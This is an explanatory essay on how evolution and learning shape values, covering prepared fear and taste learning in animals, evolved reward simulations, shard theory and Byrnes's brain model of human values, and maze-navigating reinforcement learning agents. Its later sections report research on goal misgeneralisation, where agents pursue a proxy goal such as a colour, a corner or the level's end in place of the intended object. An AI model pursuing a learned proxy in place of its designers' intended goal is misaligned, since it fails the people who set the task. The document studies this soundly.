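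Cook and Mineka think the bias probably evolved, since rhesus monkeys come from a region with many venomous snakes. They admit there is less evidence that crocodiles preyed on the monkeys' ancestors. They suggest testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and testing rhesus monkeys with harmless reptiles such as turtles. It is also unclear what the monkeys recognised, because a rubber toy has none of the sliminess or sudden movement that people mention when explaining why they dislike such animals.

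### Snakes, spiders and human fear

In 1971 Seligman applied preparedness to human phobias. Many people have a phobia of snakes, spiders or heights, but few have one of hammers, knives or electrical outlets, which are at least as likely to hurt them. Seligman proposed that evolution had prepared people to fear what threatened their distant ancestors.

The Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues began testing this in 1975. They showed people pictures, followed some of the pictures with an electric shock, and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. If the theory was right, people would learn faster to react to snakes and spiders than to flowers and mushrooms. The reactions to snakes and spiders would also fade (a process called extinction) more slowly once the shocks stopped.

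Researchers had difficulty showing that people learn prepared fears faster. Mineka's explanation is that people learn within a few trials to expect a shock after any picture, which leaves little room for a difference in speed. The case for prepared fear in humans therefore came to depend on slower extinction. Even slower extinction is an indirect sign of fear, because the change in skin conductance may only show that a picture has caught the person's attention.

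The psychologist Graham Davey proposed in the 1990s that people's expectations produced these results. Adults already believe that snakes and spiders are dangerous, so they expect a shock to follow the snake picture when an experimenter attaches electrodes to them. Davey found this expectation even in people who had been warned about shocks but never received one. On this view, the experiments measure an existing belief, which people could have picked up from stories or frightened parents.

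A strong initial expectation isn't enough to explain slow extinction, however. Suppose a snake picture starts with a value of 0.5 and an equally salient flower picture starts at zero. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, enough shocks will bring both values close to 1, and they will then fall at the same rate when the shocks stop. Davey's account therefore requires the belief that snakes are dangerous to keep influencing people's expectations during extinction, which is plausible but is an additional assumption. A 1981 experiment by Kenneth Hugdahl and Ann-Christine Kärker also fits the account poorly. Reactions to snakes and spiders faded more slowly than reactions to electrical outlets, which people have good reason to associate with shocks. However, the experiment had only 45 participants, and the result was barely significant.

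Another disputed claim is that people can learn prepared fears without being aware of the picture. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014) describes a test with pictures of snakes and wallabies, which are harmless marsupials. In half of the trial blocks, the experimenters used a visual technique to keep participants from consciously seeing the pictures. Learning occurred in those blocks, but it was no better for snakes than for wallabies.

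In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments on fear extinction, with a total of 1,887 participants. Only 10 showed slower extinction for snakes and spiders. They concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias, and suspected that the early successes from Öhman's laboratory were partly due to journals' preference for positive results.

Counting successes can be misleading, because small experiments often miss real effects. In *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice therefore reanalysed the same literature by looking at the p-values of the significant results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If there were no real effect and researchers published whatever passed this threshold,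 the published p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect would make them cluster near zero. The 11 results that Del Giudice counted as significant did cluster near zero, which suggests that selective publication cannot explain them all.

The effect appears to be very small, though. Across all the studies, Del Giudice roughly estimated that the type of picture accounted for 3.5% of the relevant variation in how reactions faded, or 1.2% without the studies from Öhman's group. An experiment of typical size, with 54 participants, would detect an effect that small between 27% and 54% of the time, so many experiments would miss it even if it is real. Del Giudice thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias, considers the evidence far from conclusive, and recommends a large study with its analysis fixed in advance.

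The human evidence therefore supports only a small and uncertain tendency for these fears to fade more slowly. The monkeys showed a much clearer effect, and Davey's explanation is hard to apply to them because they had no folklore about snakes. But the monkey evidence comes from one laboratory with a few dozen animals, and an evolutionary cause remains an inference in both species.

### Breeding a learning bias into fruit flies

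The usual way to support such an inference is to compare species that live differently. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) describes one such comparison. *Glossophaga soricina*, a bat that drinks nectar from flowers, can learn the location of food in a single trial. But when experimenters put food behind one of two very different shapes and kept swapping the shapes' positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time. By contrast, a Natterer's bat, which catches insects, quickly linked a shape with food after accidentally sliding into a round bowl of mealworms. Later, given a choice between the same bowl, now empty, and an unfamiliar square bowl full of live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. Four more bats of the species later learned to link shapes with food.

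This makes sense, because flowers stay in one place while insects move around. But the two species also differ in their senses and hunting methods, and they have evolved separately for millions of years. Any of these could be responsible. *UMSL (2014)*, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, points out that we cannot go back and find out how a behaviour evolved.

The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2014) made a learning bias evolve in fruit flies in the laboratory. They gave the flies a choice of two places to lay eggs, which differed in colour and smell. They had earlier paired one place with quinine, a bitter chemical, and eggs laid in that place did not contribute to the next generation. Flies that remembered what had come with the quinine and laid their eggs elsewhere therefore had more descendants.

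The treatments differed in which cue was worth remembering. For some populations, colour always identified the bad site, while smell did so only half the time, no better than chance. For others, smell was reliable and colour was not. In a third treatment both cues were reliable, and in a fourth neither was. Dunlap and Stephens ran these treatments for 40 generations, then tested how well flies from each population learned to link quinine with a colour and with a smell.

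Fly populations that had evolved with reliable smells and unreliable colours had become better at linking quinine with smells and worse at linking it with colours. Flies from populations where colour had been the reliable cue learned better about colour than about smell. All the flies had the same kind of experience in the tests, so the differences in what they learned came from differences between the flies.

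The fruit fly experiment is stronger evidence than any comparison of species because the experimenters controlled the suspected cause, the reliability of each cue, and kept the flies' surroundings otherwise alike. The bias evolved because flies that learned from the reliable cue left more offspring, not because the experimenters picked the best smell-learners to breed.

The experiment shows that reliability can produce a learning bias, but does not prove that it produced the biases in rats or monkeys. It also does not establish whether the new bias was a selective association. Quinine was the outcome for both cues, so the flies from the smell-reliable populations may have come to find smells more salient in general. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require a second outcome, as it would for Wilcoxon's quail.

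### When selection favours ready learning

Dunlap and Stephens had predicted the result from a mathematical model in which the main variable is how reliably a cue and an action lead to a consequence. A simplified version of the argument has three quantities. Let *r* be the probability that a cue that came with quinine before marks the bad site again, *c* the number of offspring a fly loses by laying eggs at the bad site, and *k* the cost of being able to learn, counted in offspring too. A fly that guesses between two sites loses *c*/2 on average, while a fly that avoids the cue loses (1 − *r*)*c*. Learning therefore pays when

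$$\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)c > k$$

Learning saves half of *c* if the cue is always right, but it saves nothing and still incurs *k* if the cue is right only half the time. The formula also implies that a moderately reliable cue may not be worth learning about when mistakes do little harm, but will be when they do a lot.

The same reasoning explains why the flies got worse at learning about the unreliable cue. Suppose colour is always right, smell is right half the time, and a fly trusts both equally. The two cues disagree half the time, and the fly then has to guess. It therefore chooses the bad site 25% of the time, while a fly that ignored smell would never choose it.

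High stakes also favour learning quickly. An animal that needs five bad experiences to learn a danger suffers *c* four more times than an animal that needs one, and it may not survive to the fifth. This would explain why rats learn to avoid a taste after a single illness, and why monkeys learn about snakes by watching other monkeys panic, which is much safer than being bitten. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (2016) reports simulations that support this idea. When the simulated world was both dangerous and changeable, evolution favoured agents that learned both from their parents and by observing others.

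But if a danger looks the same in every generation, an animal that avoids it from birth does better than one that has to learn. If blue always meant quinine, flies born avoiding blue would have the advantage. A readiness to learn about colour is useful when the bad colour varies between generations but stays the same during a fly's life. The laboratory monkeys fit this pattern only partly, because they had no fear of snakes at first, although snakes have presumably always been dangerous. One reason may be that many snakes are harmless, so monkeys learn from each other which local ones to fear.

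Such a bias doesn't need a separate kind of learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats prepared learning as an adjustment to ordinary associative learning. In its model, one set of parameters determines how much an association strengthens with each experience, and another determines how much it weakens, so evolution could produce both fast learning and slow fading by changing a few numbers. This is closer to the repaired Rescorla–Wagner rule, which has a separate number for each pair of cue and outcome, than to Seligman's suggestion that different associations follow different laws.

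### Evolving the reward itself

In all these experiments, the animals already disliked the outcome, such as nausea for rats or quinine for flies. The experiments tested only which cues they would link to it. But an animal's likes and dislikes must also come from somewhere. *Learning and evolution* explains that an animal's senses give it a huge amount of information, but only very indirect information about how well it is doing. Evolution may solve this problem by giving animals a way to turn what they sense into their own reward signals.

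The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991. Their agents lived in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network converted what the agent sensed into a number for how good its situation was, and this network stayed fixed for life. The action network determined the agent's moves, and the agent inherited only its starting weights. Learning made the agent more likely to repeat moves that raised the evaluation and less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

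Agents that found enough food reproduced, and those that starved or got caught died. No programmer supplied a reward or score. The offspring inherited their parents' genes with some random changes, but nothing the parents had learned. Evolution could therefore improve both what the agents found rewarding and how they behaved at birth.

Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. Agents that only evolved could not improve during their lives, so evolution had to find good behaviour directly. Agents that only learned had random evaluation networks that nothing corrected, so they could become very good at reaching situations that did nothing to keep them alive. With both processes, evolution could find a rough standard, such as treating nearby food as good, and each agent could then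 learn how to reach the food.

The combination also had a weakness. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They noticed that good inborn behaviour can hide faults in the inherited evaluation, an effect they called shielding. For example, if agents flee predators from birth, a mutation that makes predators seem attractive does little immediate harm, so selection does little to remove it. The agents' inherited rewards can then drift from what keeps them alive while their behaviour still looks well adapted.

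## Human values as products of reward, learning and inheritance

Ackley and Littman's simulated agents inherited a fixed network that scored their situation, and each agent used the scores to learn how to act. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, which holds that people acquire their values in a broadly similar way. A shard is a learned tendency that influences a person's decisions in particular contexts. Turner had previously argued that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal.

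According to the theory, genes build simple circuits that produce reward, but they can't connect those circuits to ideas a child has yet to learn. The detailed wiring of most of the brain starts out close to random. In this view, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward, and a person's values are the tendencies that build up this way. If the claim about genes is wrong, evolution could have installed a love of family directly, and learning would account for much less of what people value.

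### Why genes can't point to an idea

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) compares evolution to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will hold it, so the engineer can't pre-write a program that inspects the network and counts the trees the AI believes exist. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. The concept of death probably forms in different neurons in different people, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires at the thought of death and makes a person afraid. They also can't specify circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status.

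Sensory signals are an exception, because they enter the brain at predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could connect cells in the retina to a detector for cute faces that triggers reward.

Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same relative position in everyone, where an inborn circuit could find them. People born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in them, yet they care about others. This is evidence against detection by location, but not against every possible mechanism. Within a few months, Turner put the chance that genes can reach several interesting mental events at under 4%, then 8%, then 3%. These personal estimates changed in response to conversation and reading, not experiments.

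Imprinting shows how genes might get around the obstacle. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby, normally a parent, and later follows that parent in particular. One commenter on Turner's essay proposed that a crude inborn detector picks out roughly the right object until the chick has formed its own concept of a parent, which then takes over. This would explain why chicks sometimes imprint on a human or a glider. Turner replied that imprinting relies on cues the chick can see directly, and that there seems to be no such cue for "someone is cheating me". The two positions are fairly close. Genes don't need to locate the concept of a parent if they can arrange for the chick to learn it, but this works only where a simple cue reliably accompanies the thing to be learned.

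### From a lollipop to a value

*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes a baby who moves more or less at random and one day gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar activates an inborn reward circuit. This circuit has no information about which thoughts led to the reward, so the brain has to use a rough rule. Udell suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that was active in the last 30 seconds, except what was already active before that.

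The reward strengthens, among other things, reaching for a red disc in the middle of the visual field, so the baby becomes more likely to reach when it next sees one. If crying later happens to bring a lollipop close, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two become linked. The reward strengthens random twitches too, but twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little in the long run. With a richer picture of the world, the child can eventually plan ways to get sweets that are out of sight. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, gives a social example. A friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. The person then tends to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

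Shards depend on context, and on Filan's AI safety podcast (2023), Pope used this to explain why some people hide biscuits from themselves. Hiding them makes sense if the desire for biscuits is strong only when they are in view, while the desire to be fit is active when the person thinks ahead. If biscuits and fitness each had a fixed value, the person could compare the two and would have no reason to hide the biscuits.

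Filan, a vegan, objected that abstract principles do affect what he orders from a menu. Pope called this unusual and suggested that people learn a preference for consistency among their beliefs. The theory explains Filan's veganism less well than it explains a desire that is active only when a biscuit is in view. This is a weakness because his veganism is clearly a value in the sense of something a person pursues across situations, while the desire for a biscuit barely is. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* makes a related criticism, that the emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning but the theory doesn't address top-down influences on what people learn to value.

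The sugar reward also underdetermines which features of a lollipop a child will value, because the lollipop is red, round and on a stick, and may always come from the same parent. Under Udell's rule, the child comes to value, to some extent, every feature it can perceive that helps it get more sugar. Reward and experience therefore mostly determine what the child values. Pope similarly thinks that learning biases come mainly from data. His evidence is a small neural network that researchers trained to label points as inside or outside a circle. After training, most small changes to its weights made the circle larger or smaller, and few changed the label of just one point. The network had learned a bias towards circles from its training. Pope expects the same of brains, but nobody has measured this in one.

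### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, agrees that most of the brain learns from scratch but thinks evolution gave it a much more elaborate built-in training system. An essay in Asterisk magazine explains his model. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex, builds a picture of the world and makes plans. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired. It produces inborn reactions and the signals that train the learning subsystem, and it does some simple sensory processing of its own. One of its regions, the superior colliculus, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

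Byrnes proposes that circuits called *thought assessors* connect inborn reactions to learned ideas. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughter. It starts with input from many neurons in the learning subsystem, keeps the inputs that help it predict the reaction and weakens the rest. Babies laugh when they detect a hint of danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. The laughter assessor learns which patterns of thought precede this laughter, and as the child's concepts develop, it comes to respond to jokes and awkward moments. Byrnes thus accepts Turner's obstacle but avoids it, because genes need to specify only the reaction, and the assessor learns which concepts predict it.

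The Asterisk essay offers some biological support. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain's centre for learning associations. These findings are what one would expect if inborn teaching signals were numerous and varied, but they don't show that thought assessors exist. The essay concedes that much of the theory's biology is still missing.

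In the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022), a critique of shard theory, Byrnes objected to Pope and Turner's description of the inborn reward circuits as "crude". He guesses that describing these circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. People may have genes that affect what they find beautiful, but nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River. Byrnes also thinks that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases each part towards learning certain kinds of pattern, and that inborn rewards change with age, as they do at puberty.

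In shard theory, a child learns respect for authority from simple rewards and punishments. Byrnes suspects that inborn reactions to status also play a part, though he can't yet identify them, and he accepts that a child could learn to avoid annoying a stronger child without them. The disagreement is therefore over how much is inborn, and nobody has yet counted the inborn signals involved.

### Miller's objection from behaviour genetics

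Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that shard theory treats the newborn mind as almost a blank slate. If everyone starts with the same few simple rewards, adults' values should differ mainly because of upbringing and culture, but twin studies suggest otherwise. These studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their politics, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

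The result is a *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, within a particular population living under particular conditions. Miller relied on these figures:

| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average of 17,804 human traits, from more than 14 million twin pairs | 0.49 |
| Political values | About 0.40 |
| The five main personality traits | About 0.40 |
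| Obesity, which Miller links to how rewarding people find food | About 0.45 |
| Intelligence in infancy | About 0.20 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | About 0.80 |
| Behaviour in other animals, average | 0.24 |

Miller added that moral and religious values are also heritable, and that growing up in the same family usually has little effect on these traits. He thought the rise in heritability with age was the opposite of what shard theory predicts, because under that theory experience should gradually outweigh inborn differences.

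Pope replied that he had never expected genes to matter so little. His rough guess was that they explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is a claim about how genes influence values, and it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes's essay *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that learning from reward should produce heritable personalities, because people inherit different reward functions, and that it should make heritability rise with age. Byrnes imagines a woman, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. As a sheltered child she never hears such ideas, but as an adult she moves around, meets people and reads, and eventually she finds them. Parents can do little to prevent this. They might praise a child a few times a day, whereas a child who enjoys defiant thoughts could get that reward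 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment.

This shows that heritable values are compatible with learning from scratch. It doesn't show that Alice's reward function exists, and Byrnes calls it an open question what kind of inborn reward could favour authoritarianism. The defence also makes shard theory compatible with almost any heritability, so the figures don't support the theory either.

Miller's second argument was against Turner's reasoning about concepts. Genes build spines and hearts without scanning a finished spine, so he saw no reason why they couldn't build a fear of death. Pope answered that the difficulty is how a hardwired circuit can interact with something the brain learns later. This seems right but incomplete. A spine doesn't have to be located inside a structure that differs from person to person, but Miller also pointed out that genes can rely on regularities in the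 world, such as gravity or the presence of other people, to complete what they begin. This is close to Byrnes's proposal about thought assessors.

### What heritability leaves out

In symbols, heritability is

$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

where V_G is the variance that goes with genetic differences and V_P is the total variance. Suppose people's liking for sweets has a variance of 10, with 4 due to genetic differences and 6 to differences in experience. Its heritability is 0.4. If all children then grew up eating much the same food, so that the variance due to experience fell to 1, heritability would rise to 4/5, or 0.8, without any change in anyone's genes.

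Heritability also doesn't measure what everyone inherits alike. If all rhesus monkeys were equally ready to learn a fear of snakes, only some in a mixed group of wild-reared and laboratory monkeys would fear them, depending on what they had seen. The heritability of the fear would be close to zero, even if the readiness to learn it were entirely inherited. So if heritability were high for political values and low for fear of snakes, we couldn't tell from those figures which of the two evolution had prepared.

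Heritability estimates also can't tell us how genes have their effect. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue that starts at zero has a value of αβλ after one trial. If α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and λ is 1, the value is 0.2. A gene variant that raises any one of these numbers by half raises the value to 0.3. The variant might make the lollipop more noticeable (α), speed up learning from sugar (β) or make sugar more rewarding (λ). After many trials, a change in λ would be distinguishable because only λ alters the point at which learning stops. Changes in α and β would still look the same, since only their product matters here. Twin studies don't record people's trials in any case. Genes can also influence learning through their effects on the rest of the body. One commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that a person whose genes make them small and weak has better reason to fear aggressive people, and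 may learn to be more anxious.

Another commenter, on *The heritability of human values*, told Miller that the statistic couldn't support his conclusions. Miller asked what measure of genetic influence would be better, and the commenter admitted they didn't have one. Miller's figures still make it hard to believe that people differ only in their experiences. But we can't use them to choose between shard theory and Byrnes's model, because both allow inherited differences in reward, attention and learning speed.

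### Prepared learning as a test

Selective associations are a harder test for shard theory. Garcia's rats avoided a taste even when nausea began more than an hour after they drank. Under Udell's rule, the nausea would affect only what the rat's brain had been doing in the previous 30 seconds, so the rat would not learn to avoid the taste. Even without a delay, the rule would again imply equipotentiality, because it would treat taste, light and noise alike whatever followed them.

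Udell offers the rule only as a plausible example, and Turner's argument allows for a better one. Tastes, flashes and the shapes of snakes all reach the brain through the senses, so genes could link a taste to nausea without having to locate a learned concept. But a shard theorist who accepts this has to attribute more of the resulting value to the learner than the lollipop story suggests. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a largely sympathetic assessment, tentatively agrees that people learn their values during their lives, but considers it conceivable that the brain's evolved learning biases contain many "hacks" that would be hard to reproduce in a machine.

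A commenter on Turner's essay suggested a simpler explanation for the fear of snakes. Evolution may have made people's visual system pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, so fear becomes attached to them more often. This explanation fits poorly with Cook and Mineka's experiments on monkeys, because extra attention should make snakes easier to associate with any outcome, yet snakes had no advantage as signals for food.

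Byrnes's model explains the rat results more easily. If nausea and pain are separate signals that train separate assessors, taste could feed mainly into the nausea assessor and sound into the pain assessor. The fly's separate dopamine neurons make this layout plausible. But a model with hundreds or thousands of signals could fit almost any pattern of easy and difficult associations, so it is as open to the charge of circularity as preparedness is, unless someone specifies the signals in advance. Miller's approach offers predictions because it starts from the problem a behaviour evolved to solve. Such predictions can be wrong, since the same kind of reasoning led researchers to expect that hawks would rely on sight, when they actually relied on taste.

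### Is the bias in the reward or in the learning rule?

In an artificial agent, the reward function and the learning rule are separate pieces of code, so a programmer can change either one alone. The rat's bias toward associating nausea with taste is harder to classify. Nausea might produce a teaching signal that reaches only the taste neurons, in which case the bias looks like part of the reward system. The signal might instead reach the whole brain but change taste connections more than others, which would put the bias in the learning rule. Or taste neurons might have more connections to the neurons that respond to nausea, which would make the bias part of the architecture. The rat would avoid the same things in all three cases, so experiments like Garcia's can't distinguish them.

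Anatomy can show which connections exist, but not always whether to classify them as reward or architecture. In the fly, for example, a single type of dopamine neuron responds to certain events and sends its signal to one compartment. The same cell therefore has a response that is part of the reward and a destination that is part of the architecture.

In people, the boundary between reward and learning rule also shifts with age. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem uses what the thought assessors have learned when it computes rewards. When an adult feels ashamed after a mistake in front of an admired colleague, the shame is a punishment that depends on years of learning about colleagues. Hunger blurs the boundary in another way, because it is both a sensation that the brain learns to predict and a signal that trains it. Reward and learning rule remain useful labels for a brain, but anyone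 who assigns them percentages must first decide where to draw the boundary.

### What a childhood can reveal

Unusual development provides some evidence about what is inborn. Pope told Filan that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, and that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave almost like everyone else. Evolution presumably did little to prepare the brain for either condition, so Pope concludes that human values stay much the same despite large changes in what a person perceives and in the brain that learns them. He gave no measurements of these people's values. Both groups keep their hypothalamus and brainstem and grow up among other people, so Byrnes could attribute the similarity to the steering subsystem.

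Other signs of an inborn trait are less reliable than they look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a 1960s study of 16 societies, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no illusion. An effect that seems built into human vision may therefore depend on the surroundings people grow up in. Presence at birth isn't conclusive either. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz considered a chick's pecking innate, but later critics traced it to movements that develop inside the egg.

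Dunlap and Stephens could breed flies in environments where different cues were reliable, and Ackley and Littman could run their simulation with and without evolved, inherited rewards. Researchers can't repeat a person's childhood with a different reward system, so the nearest substitute is to compare twins. Identical twins start with nearly the same inborn rewards and way of learning, so the differences between them come from experience and chance. Fraternal twins can differ in their reward circuits, attention, learning speed and physical build all at once. A twin study can therefore show that inheritance contributes to a value, but it can't separate the effect of inherited rewards from the effects of other inherited traits.

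## Maze agents that value a colour or a shape

Researchers can change one thing and retrain an artificial agent hundreds of times. Agents that navigate small mazes need little enough compute to make this practical. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) began the work on colour and shape in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. They then put the trained agent in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line.

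As with the red cross, the reward had favoured neither colour nor shape. A designer who wanted the agent to collect lines would call its choice of the gem goal misgeneralisation, but one who wanted it to collect yellow things would be satisfied.

The agent saw only the pixels of the maze image. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely through small updates. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Both took their input from a shared convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns.

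Langosco and colleagues expected agents to adopt whichever matching goal was easiest to learn, for instance because it relied on simpler features. In another maze experiment, they always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. This bias survived some evidence against it. The agent still went to the corner after training in which the cheese was only somewhere near it, until the area where the cheese could appear became quite large. In CoinRun, a game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run right and skipped the coin when it was somewhere else. But they did much better once the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

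The critic and the actor in CoinRun learned different things. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. Both parts had experienced the same levels and rewards, so a learning bias may differ between the parts of a single agent.

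### What the agent sees as yellow

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result with the yellow gem and found that the software shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes this reduces a line or gem to between one and four coloured pixels, and in a sample of 100 levels the line disappeared completely about half the time, compared with about 20% for the gem. The yellow line and the yellow gem were also slightly different shades. Because an agent can't pursue a shape it can't see, the 89% is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it appears.

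They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, and drew new objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. When one of the two objects was invisible, an agent still touched it first by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

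The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before, and a few had no preference. When the experimenters made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Both groups navigated well. This change would be surprising if the agents simply valued colour over shape, because green is no closer to yellow than red is.

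The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward each way. On a black background, these are the objects it can see in each:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
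|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line at all, so it goes to the gem and seems to value colour. If the line is green, it looks as bright as the gem to this agent, which can then tell them apart only by shape. If the agent has learned anything about lines, it will choose the line and seem to value shape. The results are reversed for an agent that relies on the red grid.

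The textures complicated the first experiment because their colours were spread unevenly over the three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the tests with red and green lines gave similar results. They also offered these agents a red line and a green line together to gauge which grid each agent used. The agents split about evenly between the two lines, though many had no strong preference.

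This preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). The experimenters had expected a closer match. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned mainly about shape but also weakly preferred green.

A further result fits the explanation badly. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, so the line was visible only in the red grid. They then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that grid. The agents should all have chosen the line or had no preference, but about half of them pursued each object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

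Even so, the experiments change the description of what the first agent valued. A person watching it would say it liked yellow things, but it may have been pursuing brightness in the green grid, which people don't perceive separately. The architecture's encoding of the image made three simple signals available, and two of them worked equally well for a yellow line.

### How much depends on the seed

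The agents in each group had the same reward, network and learning rule, and differed only in random seed. To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and gave each agent eleven tests of 1,000 mazes each.

Only one of the 512 agents, called Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. Another strongly preferred purple lines and did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain these results, because in a test of 1,000 mazes chance would usually shift a preference by only one or two percentage points. It is less certain how often such agents arise. One case in 512, usually summarised as 1 in 500, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

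Later work has found large seed effects on other measures. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) found them in ability rather than preference. Its agents on an 8 × 8 grid differed only in their seed and had similar results in training, but their success rates in evaluation ranged from 26% to 67%. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. The two rewards gave average scores of about 0.03 and 0.08 on a measure of behavioural dependence, but the three runs with the accuracy reward alone ranged from −0.07 to 0.11, so comparing a single run of each could have given a very different result.

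### The preferences of 298 agents

Brown and Young (2026) went further by giving agents more than one goal in succession and trying to predict what they would value from their training history alone. Their mazes were 8 × 8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. Each square was 16 pixels wide, which let the agent make out shapes coarsely. Training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Green, the circle and the hollow diamond appeared only in the tests.

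The experiment used 298 agents, each trained with PPO and a convolutional network. Some agents had a single goal throughout. Others trained on one object and then on a second, and some had to reach the goal with a different object in the maze as a distractor. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs, and every agent faced every pair.

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object a score using the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

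$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If object A leads by 400 points, the agent should choose it about 91% of the time. Reaching neither object counted as a third competitor with a score of zero, so the agent usually fails to pursue an object with a negative score.

Elo scores work only if an agent's choices are reasonably coherent. An agent that chose rings over crosses, crosses over diamonds and diamonds over rings would have no consistent set of scores. Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore stable across many situations they had never trained in, including some with new colours and shapes. This is good evidence that the agents had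 values in the sense used here, although all the situations were mazes of the same kind.

Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross later strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one rewarded for reaching a red diamond preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. The cross influenced agents' preferences more than any other feature. Black was the weakest colour, perhaps because the walls were also black, and agents with a black goal learned to pursue its shape.

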